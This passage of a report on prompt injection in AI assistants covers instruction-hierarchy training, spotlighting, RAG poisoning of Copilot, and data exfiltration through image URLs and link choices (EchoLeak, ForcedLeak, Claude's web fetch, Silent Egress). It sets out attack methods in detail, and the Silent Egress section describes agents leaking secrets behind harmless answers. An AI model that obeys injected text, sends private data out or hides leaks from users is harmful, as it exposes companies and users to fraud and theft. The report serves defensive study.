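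Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a more recent version of this training at OpenAI. They define the ranking, which again runs from system messages down to tool output, by starting with *B*₀, the set of all possible responses, and narrowing the set one role at a time. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy role *i*'s instructions, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

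A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one.

During training, a second model acts as the attacker. It writes a low-ranked message that conflicts with a high-ranked instruction, tries it on the model being trained, and revises it based on the result. A short program, rather than another model, grades the trained model's response. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that failures would reflect the conflict and not the difficulty of the task. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. The training raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

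The rule also has a limit that better training would not remove. It only settles conflicts, and an injected value doesn't have to conflict with anything. If Alice says only "pay the latest invoice", the fraudster's account number is compatible with both her instruction and the developer's, so the rule allows it. Under a stricter default in OpenAI's Model Spec, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model should treat instructions inside attachments and tool outputs as information. But the model still needs an account number, which normally comes from the invoice. OpenAI also expects agents to fill in details that users leave out, while taking care over side effects.

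The ranks are coarse as well. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five levels, tied to fixed role labels, and that it is unclear whether they can handle many more. When Alice's assistant searches the company's files, a memo from the finance director and an invoice from a stranger get the same rank because both arrive as tool output.

Chen and colleagues tried to copy the parameterised query more directly. In their system, StruQ, the application supplies the instructions and the data separately. Ordinary software joins them with reserved separators and deletes anything in the data that imitates a separator. Chen and colleagues train the model on examples with extra instructions in the data section, which it learns to ignore. The software enforces part of this separation, because an attacker cannot forge the boundary, but how the model treats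 text in the data section is still learned behaviour. StruQ stopped nearly all handwritten attacks, but automatically optimised attacks often succeeded, and Chen and colleagues call it "not yet fully secure".

### Marking untrusted text

Marking needs no new training. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways for an application to make outside text look different before a model reads it:

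- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so that the mark runs all the way through.
- Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which capable models can read.

In each case, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can fake the end of the marked text. Datamarking and encoding cut the attack success rate to a few percent or less in most of their tests. Encoding worked best, but GPT-3.5 often misread the encoded text, so they recommend it only for stronger models. The evidence is dated and rather narrow, since they tested GPT models from 2023 on a thousand synthetic documents, all carrying variations of one simple attack that asked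 the model to reply with a single keyword.

Hines and colleagues explain the effect as a continuous signal of where the text came from. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a less encouraging explanation. It reports on a variant that inserts a control token into emails at fixed intervals, roughly doubling the number of tokens in the marked text. The variant worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack, so the model was less likely to react to them. In that case, the marking does more to disrupt the attacker's instruction than to show the model whose instruction it is. Google's variant is not identical to datamarking, and the finding may not apply to every form of marking, but it is a reason to doubt that a low attack rate means the model has learned to separate sources.

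### Impossible, or only unguaranteed?

Several papers from 2026 try to prove that no defence of this kind can be complete. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts a word into the same list of numbers whoever wrote it. They then ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

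*P* = ½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. With a TV of 0.98, for example, even the best possible method would be wrong 1% of the time.

The overlap is certain for single words as they enter the model. Deeper in the model, a word's representation also reflects its position and the words around it, including the markers that show whose message it is in. Pant and colleagues assume that the two sets overlap there too. This is plausible given how often attacks succeed, but much of the proof depends on it. They also argue that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour on infinitely many ways of encoding a text. That argument shows that a guarantee is missing, but not that an attack exists.

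The property that Pant and colleagues prove unattainable is that decisions such as whether to call a tool depend on what untrusted text means and not on how it is encoded. This differs from resistance to injection, because a model that obeyed every order in every invoice, whatever the encoding, would have the property and still be open to injection. The theorem also does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or designs in which an external policy engine authorises tool calls, so it does not rule out the runtime check that Mellafe Zuvic recommends.

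*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) covers an even narrower case, software that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. If the software gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave unchanged at least one prompt on the exact border of safety. The proof does not cover defences that can reject some prompts.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make an argument that does not depend on how models represent text. Suppose an agent receives an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real or invented. If the agent cannot check, it sees the same thing in both cases and must grant the refund with the same probability, *p*. It then grants a fraudulent refund with probability *p* and blocks an honest one with probability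 1 − *p*, so reducing either error increases the other.

This would also be true of a human clerk, and of a model that perfectly separated instructions from data. The remedy is verification, such as a signed approval or a call to the head of department. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their proof does not show that such pairs of worlds always exist, because that depends on what a particular agent can check. They expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

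Even with these proofs, the NCSC's argument shows only that developers currently have no guarantee that a model that reads everything in one sequence will resist attack. This is a serious problem for anyone who planned to rely on the model alone, but a system containing such a model could still be made secure as far as the argument shows.

### Where the analogy strains

Hardy's compiler would have overwritten BILL every time a customer named it, so a programmer could reproduce the fault, change the code and confirm the repair. A model's output depends on chance and the exact wording of the prompt, so a hundred safe runs are evidence that the next will be safe, but not proof. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat training a model to rank instructions as a useful first filter and leave the final decision to software outside the model. They also note that, unlike in the operating-system case,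 authority in an agent is spread over users, operators, sub-agents and services, and the attacker's request arrives as content in a document instead of an explicit call to a program.

Because the request is ordinary prose, the attacker needs less knowledge. Tymshare's customer had to find out the file name BILL, but Lan and colleagues note that someone writing a web page can steer an agent without knowing the names or formats of its tools. Prose can cause trouble even when nobody is attacking, as in what Hines and colleagues call "accidental" injection, where a model acts on instructions meant for a human reader.

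The text may not contain an instruction. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers an agent that chooses software to install and reads a false claim about a competing product. The claim contains no instruction, and installing the other product serves the user's goal, so a defence that looks for instructions or departures from the task finds neither. Siu and colleagues face a related difficulty with their definition, which counts text as an instruction if it caused the action. They concede that this is a yes-or-no test for something that comes in degrees.

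The analogy is most awkward when a user wants the agent to follow a document. If Alice tells the assistant to do the tasks in a note, the note's instructions become part of her request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well models track this kind of permission. They gave an email assistant messages that invited an automatic reply, and varied whether the user had asked for replies or only for a summary. When the user wanted only a summary, Llama 3.3 70B still sent a reply about half the time. SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection, did so more than 85% of the time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign may have learned to resist the typical form of an injection, which these polite business emails did not have.

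A model can also treat permission for one request as permission for another. In a separate test, a colleague's email asked for a task that the user had authorised and for a message to an outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, and in 12% when the user had explicitly said that such messages needed approval. Surapani and colleagues attribute the problem to the way people delegate. A user who writes "triage these tickets" gives a goal but doesn't list permitted operations, recipients and time limits that software could enforce. At Tymshare, by contrast, the access rules specified exactly which files the customer could write to.

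Rajani and colleagues' distinction between explicit and implicit designation helps sort these cases, although applying it to language models is an inference that their 2016 paper does not make. Suppose the invoice names a confidential file, and the assistant finds the file with its own access and emails it to the supplier. This is explicit designation, as with BILL, and capabilities would help because the supplier would have to pass the assistant a capability for the file and has none. Now suppose the assistant properly holds the right to pay this supplier, and the invoice changes the amount or makes the model more likely to pay without asking Alice. This is implicit designation, because nobody has passed the assistant a reference, and capabilities prevent it only under restrictions that would make most programs useless.

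Rajani and colleagues proposed provenance tracking to address implicit designation, but it is harder to apply to a language model. Their lower-overhead form of tracking follows values as a program copies and combines them. Inside a model, any part of the prompt can influence any later token, so there is no clear path to follow. The safe assumption is that everything the model produces after reading the invoice should get the same low level of trust as the supplier, which has much the same effect as the privilege rule that David C recommends. This would block the honest payment as well as the fraudulent one. For Alice to get her bills paid, the account number has to come from somewhere the invoice cannot influence, such as the company's own supplier records, or someone has to approve it.

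## Systems that only retrieve and answer

Version A of Alice's assistant cannot pay anyone, so the company loses money only if Alice reads the fraudster's account number in an answer and makes the payment herself. But other people can still misuse the assistant's right to read the company's files, which may include files that the person asking is not allowed to open. They can also misuse the trust of its readers, who expect an answer to reflect what the files contain. This trust gives the assistant an influence over decisions that the author of a stray document would not have alone, although it is not authority in the strict sense, since no computer system grants it.

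An employee can misuse the system's read access to see the salary folder by asking a question. Someone can also mislead a colleague by writing a document that the system retrieves when the colleague asks a question. The document's writer normally learns nothing, unless the answer leaks data through a link or an image.

### A false sales report

In 2024, RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed how one employee could use Copilot for Microsoft 365 to mislead another. In their fictional company, a regional manager writes sales reports that an executive director relies on to decide where to expand. A saleswoman in the manager's division wants to damage the company's business in the region. She can save files to the shared drive, where Copilot will find them, but she cannot change the manager's report or the director's questions.

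The manager's report showed that sales of fleece jackets had risen in three parts of the region and proposed expanding into a fourth. The saleswoman saved her own report, which described falling sales and a decision to close the operation. Her first attempt failed because, when the director asked about jacket sales, Copilot summarised both reports, named their authors and linked to both files. RoyChowdhury and colleagues assume that a director who saw the contradiction would become suspicious and question the saleswoman's report.

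The saleswoman then added text meant for the model instead of a human reader, and Copilot answered from her report alone. She had no right to delete the manager's true report, but she had removed it from the answer that the director saw. The answer still linked to her file, so the director could have looked up who wrote it. After she added more text, Copilot gave the false account without any source. Another version made Copilot treat both reports as confidential and refuse to discuss jacket sales at all.

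RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how quickly these effects appeared. They filled a drive on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, with documents generated from a public question-answering dataset. They then added the planted documents and kept asking Copilot the same question until its answer changed.

| Effect on Copilot's answer | 100 genuine documents, 1 planted | 500 genuine documents, 50 planted |
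|---|---|---|
| Uses only the planted document | 74 seconds | 406 seconds |
| Omits the source | 213 seconds | 687 seconds |
| Refuses to answer | 284 seconds | 712 seconds |

They attribute the delays to indexing, which took longer when more documents covered the same topic. The first effect also took longer when the attacker could open fewer of the genuine documents. With 500 genuine documents and five planted ones, it took 336 seconds when the attacker could open all the genuine documents and 587 seconds when the attacker could open only half.

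These figures measure speed, and the paper gives no success rate. Some of the answers it prints combine revenues from the true report with declines from the false one, so they may be illustrations rather than exact records.

On the project's website, RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe two victims, the model and the person who reads its answer. They report that the problem also occurred in retrieval systems using LLaMA, Vicuna and OpenAI's models, and they put most of the blame on companies that set up access controls badly. Their own example does not fit that explanation well, because the saleswoman only shared a report with colleagues, which most companies have to allow, and the director was entitled to read it.

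### Copilot since 2024

The researchers presented their work at the DEF CON security conference in 2024, and Microsoft contacted them afterwards, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In its later security documentation, Microsoft describes classifiers that look for and block injected instructions at several layers. Users must start or approve actions such as sending an email, and Microsoft has removed unnecessary routes for data to leave.

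Only some of this would help the director. Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which catch an attack some of the time, from deterministic ones, which apply every time. Its deterministic blocking covers known ways of sending data out, but a false sales report sends nothing out. The director's protection therefore depends mostly on the classifiers, and Microsoft's security documentation gives no detection rate for them. In August 2026, Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reported new protection against injections in email, where attackers can hide text that Copilot later finds through search, but the saleswoman used the shared drive.

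The timings from 2024 are probably out of date as well. Microsoft now says it indexes new files on shared SharePoint sites daily and changes to existing files immediately. A new false report might therefore take much longer to reach the director than it did in the experiment, while an edit to an existing report might take effect sooner.

The saleswoman's first report contained only false information, so a classifier that looks for instructions has nothing to detect in it. The report failed because Copilot also found the true one and presented the two side by side. Researchers who study poisoned document collections have tested how often a model bases its answer on false text even when it also retrieves true text.

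### Poisoned document collections

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack in which an attacker plants a few passages in a collection so that the system gives a chosen false answer to a chosen question. The attacker might edit a Wikipedia page, publish a fake news story or, as an employee, save a file to a company's knowledge base. In the harder version of the test, the attacker cannot see the collection, query the model or examine the search software.

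Let *Q* be the question, *R* the false answer and *E*(*Q*) the set of *k* passages that the search returns. Zou and colleagues design a planted passage *P* to meet two conditions:

*P* ∈ *E*(*Q*) and LLM(*Q*, {*P*}) = *R*.

The first condition puts *P* in the prompt. The second requires the model to give the false answer when *P* is the only passage it receives. Neither requires *P* to contain an instruction. *P* can just state something false, and the model then answers from the retrieved text, as its designers intended.

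Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions. Those five passages were only about two in a million of the collection, but the model reads only what the search returns. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, points out that the search in this kind of test returned five passages, so the planted ones could take all five places. When they did, the model had no true passage to compare them with.

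Korn planted one passage per question in a collection of about the same size and let the search return ten passages. Korn used 921 test questions for which the search already found a correct passage, and compared four designs that ran on GPT-5-mini and could only retrieve and answer. Each question had a passage written to rank highly and persuade the model, and a false passage with no such tricks.

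| Design | Correct before planting | Misled by the persuasive passage | Misled by the plain passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 92.0% | 81.9% | 30.7% |
| Model may search again | 92.4% | 43.8% | 9.4% |
| One copy of the model per passage, which then debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Model writes code to compare whole articles | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% |

The last two columns count only questions that the design had answered correctly before the attack. The debating design often gave no answer even without an attack, perhaps because Korn's version differed from the original. The most resistant design received about 2,600 passages per question instead of ten, so Korn cannot tell whether it resisted because it reasoned better or because the planted passage was outnumbered.

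The second row matters for version A because searching again is an ordinary use of a read-only tool. The design halved the success rate without adding a check on who wrote a passage, but more than two in five of the persuasive passages still worked.

A company can have this problem without an attacker. Korn uses the plain passages to represent ordinary errors, such as an outdated policy that nobody removed. The search found these passages only about 61.5% of the time. When it did, the simplest design repeated the false answer for 49.3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

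Other repetitions of the *PoisonedRAG* attack have had mixed results. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports success rates of 42% to 53% on one set of questions and 26% to 86% on another, using three small open models. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction by J. Lin in which the attack weakened as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand. This seems hard to reconcile with 97% success among millions of passages. Perhaps a larger collection weakens the attack only when it contains more true passages close enough to the question to compete with the poisoned ones for retrieval.

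Some earlier evidence suggests that the choice of model matters too. Korn summarises RAG Security Bench, a 2025 comparison of 13 attacks and seven defences. Its planted texts also worked in more advanced retrieval systems, but systems built on Claude resisted them markedly better than the others.

Most of these tests assume that the attacker knows the exact question and that the planted passage enters the index whole. In practice, chunking can split the passage, and users phrase questions in their own way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, dropped both assumptions and found that earlier attacks became much weaker. A slight rewording of the question could halve their success. Hu and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because they also trained a model to write passages that survive chunking and rewording. These passages were up to 1.68 times as effective at producing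 false answers as those from earlier attacks.

The 97% figure is therefore best read as the result of a test that favoured the attacker. Korn's 81.9% for a single passage in a simple system is more worrying in one respect, because the model was also given true passages. But that test still assumes the attacker knows the question, and it used GPT-5-mini, which is far from the strongest model now available.

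Defences are also hard to compare. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions with and without planted passages, and with and without each defence. The defences prevented some false answers but introduced others that contained the attacker's answer. The defences also ranked differently depending on whether a model had to endorse the false answer or only mention it for the attack to count as successful.

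### An index with broader rights than its users

The other weakness is that users can get information from files they are not allowed to read. Suppose the company builds version A's index with a service account that can open every file, including those in the salary folder. Unless a programmer arranges otherwise, the software does not copy the folder's access list. The similarity score depends only on the question and the text, so any employee who asks about salaries can get an answer drawn from the folder. The file server would have blocked this employee from opening the folder, but version A answers from its index without checking the file server's permissions.

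A retrieval system that doesn't check the user's permissions is a confused deputy in the narrow sense, because an employee can ask an ordinary question and get an answer drawn from documents they aren't allowed to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a system as "a search that does not know who is asking". Several early vector databases, which store the indexes these systems search, had no authentication at all. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports a test on a system shared by several customer organisations, in which 98% to 100% of the probes returned another organisation's data when retrieval had no permission checks.

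Deleted files create a related problem, because the index is a separate copy. RoyChowdhury and colleagues deleted files from SharePoint and kept asking Copilot about them. Copilot continued to use a deleted false report for about 42 seconds and a deleted genuine document for about 164 seconds. When they removed the text but kept the file, it used the old information for up to about 183 seconds. During that time a reader could receive a false answer that cites a dead link. The researchers also describe an owner who shares a confidential file by mistake and withdraws access before anyone opens it. Copilot may have indexed the file before then and can still use it in an answer.

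Changes to permissions can take longer to reach an index than changes to text. Companies can use connectors to add material from services such as Jira or Salesforce to Copilot's index. Microsoft warns that a change to a user's or group's permissions may take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot. Until recently, the connectors updated these permissions only when they reread the whole source, by default usually once a day. More frequent updates became generally available in July 2026, according to a roadmap entry that Microsoft (2025) has since updated.

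Some data can stay in a retrieval system's storage after it is deleted. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, describes research on "soft deletion", in which software marks an entry as deleted without removing it. The list of numbers representing a deleted chunk of text remained in the index until someone rebuilt it, and an attacker with access to the stored lists could partly reconstruct the text. The reconstruction scored 0.207 on a scale of textual overlap from 0 to 1, and zero when the researchers changed the encryption keys periodically. In a separate test on clinical notes, the attack scored only 0.009 even without a defence. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a reconstruction tool that couldn't handle medical language, so the low score doesn't show that the notes were safe. The attack requires a copy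 of the index, not just permission to ask questions.

### Permission checks at query time

The usual remedy is to check the user's permissions each time they ask a question. Microsoft keeps one index for a whole organisation but returns results only from files that the user may open, which its documentation calls "security trimming". If version A works this way, the salary chunks never enter the prompt when an employee asks about salaries, so the model cannot reveal them however the employee phrases the question. The employee gets an answer based on other files or no answer.

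The order of the steps affects how well this works. Suppose Alice may open one chunk in twenty, spread evenly through the index. If the software finds the ten closest chunks and then removes the forbidden ones, she gets half a chunk on average. The software would have to find about 200 chunks to give her ten. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes two problems with filtering after the search. Most of the search effort goes to material that the user cannot read, and the search misses permitted results unless it looks further. The paper proposes organising the index by access rights, so that each search covers only permitted chunks.

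Filtering results after a search can also reveal information about the hidden files. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes attacks on search engines whose ranking scores use statistics from the whole collection, including files that the user cannot see.

A second approach keeps the text and its permissions in one database, which applies those permissions to each row it reads. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested this on 50,000 documents and report that it eliminated both leaks between tenants and the delay between updating a document and updating the index. They used a controlled benchmark, and a large company's overlapping groups and exceptions would be harder to handle.

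Checking the answer is much less reliable than checking the search. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a filter stopped a system from copying long passages word for word, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. In their survey of 118 papers, adaptive attackers recovered protected information in 38% of the studies that measured copying in answers, but in only 4% of those that measured whether a system kept users away from forbidden documents. The first group is small, and few of the papers tested adaptive attackers, so weak testing may partly explain the gap.

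A permission check also cannot protect content whose permissions are too broad. An administrator who sets up a connector can make all its content visible to everyone, and Microsoft then applies none of the source's own restrictions. More often, people share files too widely and nobody notices, because few colleagues would come across them. An assistant that searches everything a user may open makes these files easy to find.

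Microsoft therefore offers administrators a setting that keeps a sensitive site out of search and Copilot without changing who may open its files. Files that a user had opened recently could still appear in Copilot despite this setting. *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (Office 365 IT Pros, August 2026) describes a change that removes this gap.

Software errors can also stop the rules from working. In January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential, despite company policies meant to prevent this. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation, a "code issue" that affected messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the bug. The failed policy was supposed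 to keep labelled material from Copilot even when the user could read it, and was separate from the check on who may open a file.

None of these repairs would have helped the sales director. The saleswoman shared her report with him or her, so it would pass every permission check and even a perfectly secure index would return it. The same is true of a supplier's invoice that Alice is allowed to open. Permission checks determine who may read a document, but they don't establish whether its author is honest or whether the text is aimed at the model. Stricter sharing would reduce the number of people who could place a document in front of the director, but it would also keep out documents the director needs. RoyChowdhury and colleagues doubt that any company can divide its data perfectly and still run smoothly.

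### The person who acts on the answer

A false answer does no damage until someone believes it and acts on it. The director still has to close the sales operation, and Alice still has to enter the fraudster's account number, so the company's ordinary procedures might prevent the harm. The director might call the regional manager before dismissing the staff. Alice might compare the account number with the supplier's earlier invoices, whereas Version B could make the payment before anyone checked it.

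Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, write that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. "Harmless" is too strong for a chatbot whose readers use its answers to make decisions. The text may also cause harm just by being read, as when the salary folder reaches an employee who should not see it. The disclosure is complete as soon as the answer appears, and no further human decision limits it.

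Relying on the reader to catch errors has an obvious weakness, because people use these assistants to avoid reading the sources. Microsoft advises users to apply their own judgment to Copilot's answers, but a director who opened every report to check would save little time. A successful attack can also remove the signs that would prompt a check. In the failed attempt, the director saw two reports that contradicted each other. After the saleswoman addressed the model, the contradiction disappeared, and later the source did too. For this reason, Korn ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, worse than giving both versions or no answer.

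There is little evidence on how people respond to false answers. The director described by RoyChowdhury and colleagues is fictional, and Korn used a language model to grade the answers, so neither study measured how often readers would act on a false one. Microsoft offers indirect evidence. Its analysis of web pages and security data found numerous real attempts to make assistants favour particular products, using "Summarize with AI" buttons that also saved a recommendation in the assistant's memory. The people behind these attempts evidently expect readers to follow the advice. However, we cannot tell from the attempts alone how many purchases they influenced, and Microsoft's account of a finance chief who receives such a recommendation while choosing a supplier is invented. The attempts also depend on an assistant that can save information for later, which is more than retrieving and answering.

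Readers can also spread a false answer without making a major decision. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an employee who copies Copilot's answer into a new document and shares it. The false figures then appear under an honest colleague's name, and Copilot may retrieve them when someone else asks. If the saleswoman deletes her original report, the copy remains, and it may no longer be possible to trace the figures to her.

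The protection that a reader provides also disappears if the company passes the answers to other software. For example, if it connects version A to a program that extracts an account number from each answer and prepares a payment, the fraudster no longer has to convince Alice, even though version A can still only retrieve and answer.

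## Links, images and web fetches that carry data out

Version A of Alice's assistant cannot send data out as long as it only displays plain text on her screen. Many products also display images and links or open web pages, and each of these features sends a request whose address can contain data from the model's prompt. An outsider may be able to use such a product to obtain the contents of the salary folder, even if the company calls it read-only because it has no tool for sending mail or changing records.

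### How an address carries data

A web address identifies a server and can also include text for that server to process. When Alice searches an online shop for printer paper, her browser requests an address that contains those words. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request. An attacker therefore needs a model to write private data into an address on the attacker's server, and a program to request that address. The request itself delivers the data, whatever the server sends back.

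Several programs can make the request that carries data out. If an answer contains an image, Alice's browser requests it as soon as the answer appears. If the answer contains a link, the browser requests the page when she clicks. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch linked pages to show previews. The security company PromptArmor points out that a preview makes the same kind of request as a click, so an assistant that answers inside a messaging app can leak data even if nobody clicks the link. A program posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages, a remedy that Willison (2024) relays from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. An assistant that opens web pages also makes requests, usually from its provider's servers.

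Data can also leak without appearing in the address. Microsoft describes covert channels, in which an outsider learns something from whether a tool call happens. One such call can reveal one yes-or-no fact.

This fits the confused deputy pattern. The outsider cannot read Alice's files, but the assistant can, and her browser will request any image an answer contains. Cross-site request forgery exploits the browser in a similar way, but here the outsider wants the request itself because it carries the data.

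Rehberger reported the image channel to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft restricted images in Bing Chat that May, while OpenAI showed little interest in fixing the problem. OpenAI released a partial fix in December 2023. Willison (2023) reports that ChatGPT began checking whether an image was safe before displaying it, but did not block outside images altogether.

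*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 cases of the same weakness in products from Google, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and others. This kind of data theft requires private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, and vendors usually responded by blocking that route. Willison says they fixed almost all the cases promptly, but OpenAI was slow to fix the ChatGPT case. Its first partial repair came eight months after April 2023, the date Willison gives for that case.

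### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could obtain a company's confidential data by emailing one of its employees. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the flaw. Microsoft's Copilot searches a user's mailbox as well as the company's files, so a single question could bring a stranger's email and internal documents into the same prompt. Instructions in the email led the model to include an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's address. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the data out of the company.

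Microsoft had protections at several points along this route, but all had gaps. A classifier checked for injected instructions but passed the email, which read like a note to a human colleague. Software removed external links from answers but recognised only some of the ways to write one. The browser accepted images only from an approved list of domains, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other servers on request, so the browser's request reached the attacker through Teams. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email.

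The attacker could obtain anything in the model's prompt, including the chat history and any files or messages Copilot had retrieved. Copilot could not send email on its own, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, but the attack did not require this. Ravia compares the model to a privileged program that an unprivileged one uses to reach protected resources, which also fairly describes Hardy's compiler.

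Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Ravia believes that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack before the fix.

Reddy and Gujral match eight possible defences to the steps of the attack. They expect that either restricting network requests or having people review outside content would stop the final leak. They do not expect labelling or separating the text in the prompt to stop it. They ran no experiments, so these are reasoned judgments, and two of them look doubtful. First, they judge that keeping outside email out of answers about internal matters would not stop the leak, but they write elsewhere that EchoLeak would then fail "by design". The second statement seems right, because an email that never enters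 the prompt cannot steer the model. They also judge that a list of allowed addresses would have worked, but Microsoft already had a list of allowed domains for images, and the attack went through one of them.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with a company's customer records. In July 2025, Noma Security found that an outsider could use an agent to extract those records. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and says that the flaw affected organisations using Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns entries from a public web form into sales records. Anyone could fill in the form, and when an employee later asked the agent about the new entry, the model read whatever that person had written.

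The data again left in the address of an image. Salesforce had told browsers to load images only from approved domains, but the approved list included one whose registration had expired. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, quotes Noma's finding that the domain was available for purchase. Willison describes how the researchers registered it and received data about sales leads in their server logs. The entry was presumably correct when Salesforce added it to the list. Hardy's output code also became wrong because of a change elsewhere.

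Salesforce took back the domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its AI products. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* dates the public disclosure to 25 September, after the repair. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators must add every outside domain their agents need to the list or risk disrupting the service. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes the same approach in a newer assistant, which removes all web addresses by default and requires an administrator who connects Google Drive to approve its address separately.

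### The gap in Claude's web fetch tool

Anthropic tried to prevent this kind of leak in the tool that lets its Claude models open web pages. Before July 2026, Anthropic's developer guide, *Web fetch tool*, stated that the tool could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, the developer's own tools, a web search or a previously fetched page. If a hostile page told the model to add Alice's salary to an address and open it, ordinary software would block the request because that exact address had not appeared before.

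Willison (2025) liked the idea when the tool came out but noticed that the rule was looser than one that accepted only the user's own addresses. In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul showed why this mattered. Links on a fetched page also counted as having appeared, so an attacker could write any number of them in advance. The model never had to put private data into an address, because its choice among the attacker's addresses could convey the data. A choice among *n* links can convey up to

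log₂ *n* bits.

With one link for each of the 26 letters of the alphabet, each request carries about 4.7 bits, so a series of requests can spell out a name one letter at a time.

Paul's demonstration worked against Claude's ordinary chat product, which had access to memories of the user's earlier conversations. Willison (2026) reports that the demonstration obtained the user's name, home city and employer. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb points out that the tool sent personal information to a stranger even though it could make only GET requests, the type browsers use to read pages, and could not submit a form or write to a website.

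Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links found on fetched pages. According to both Willison and Hackaday's *This Week In Security*, the company had already identified the problem internally, so it did not pay Paul a reward. The developers' guide had warned that some risk of leaks remained, and advised anyone worried about it to turn the tool off, limit the number of requests or restrict the tool to known domains.

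### A leak behind an ordinary answer

In each of these cases, researchers showed that a leak was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed. Lan and colleagues measured this in the *Silent Egress* experiment, using an agent that ran entirely on their own machines with qwen2.5:7b, a small open model. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, and the software added the page's title, description and text to the prompt. The prompt also contained a secret, and the page contained an instruction to send it to a server the researchers controlled.

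Lan and colleagues placed the instruction in one of four parts of the page, such as the title or the description used in link previews. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent sent a request to the collecting server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the user saw a harmless answer with no sign of the leak. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

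Anyone who judged this agent by its answers would therefore have missed nearly every leak. A user could also miss the instruction, because people don't normally see the description a website supplies for previews.

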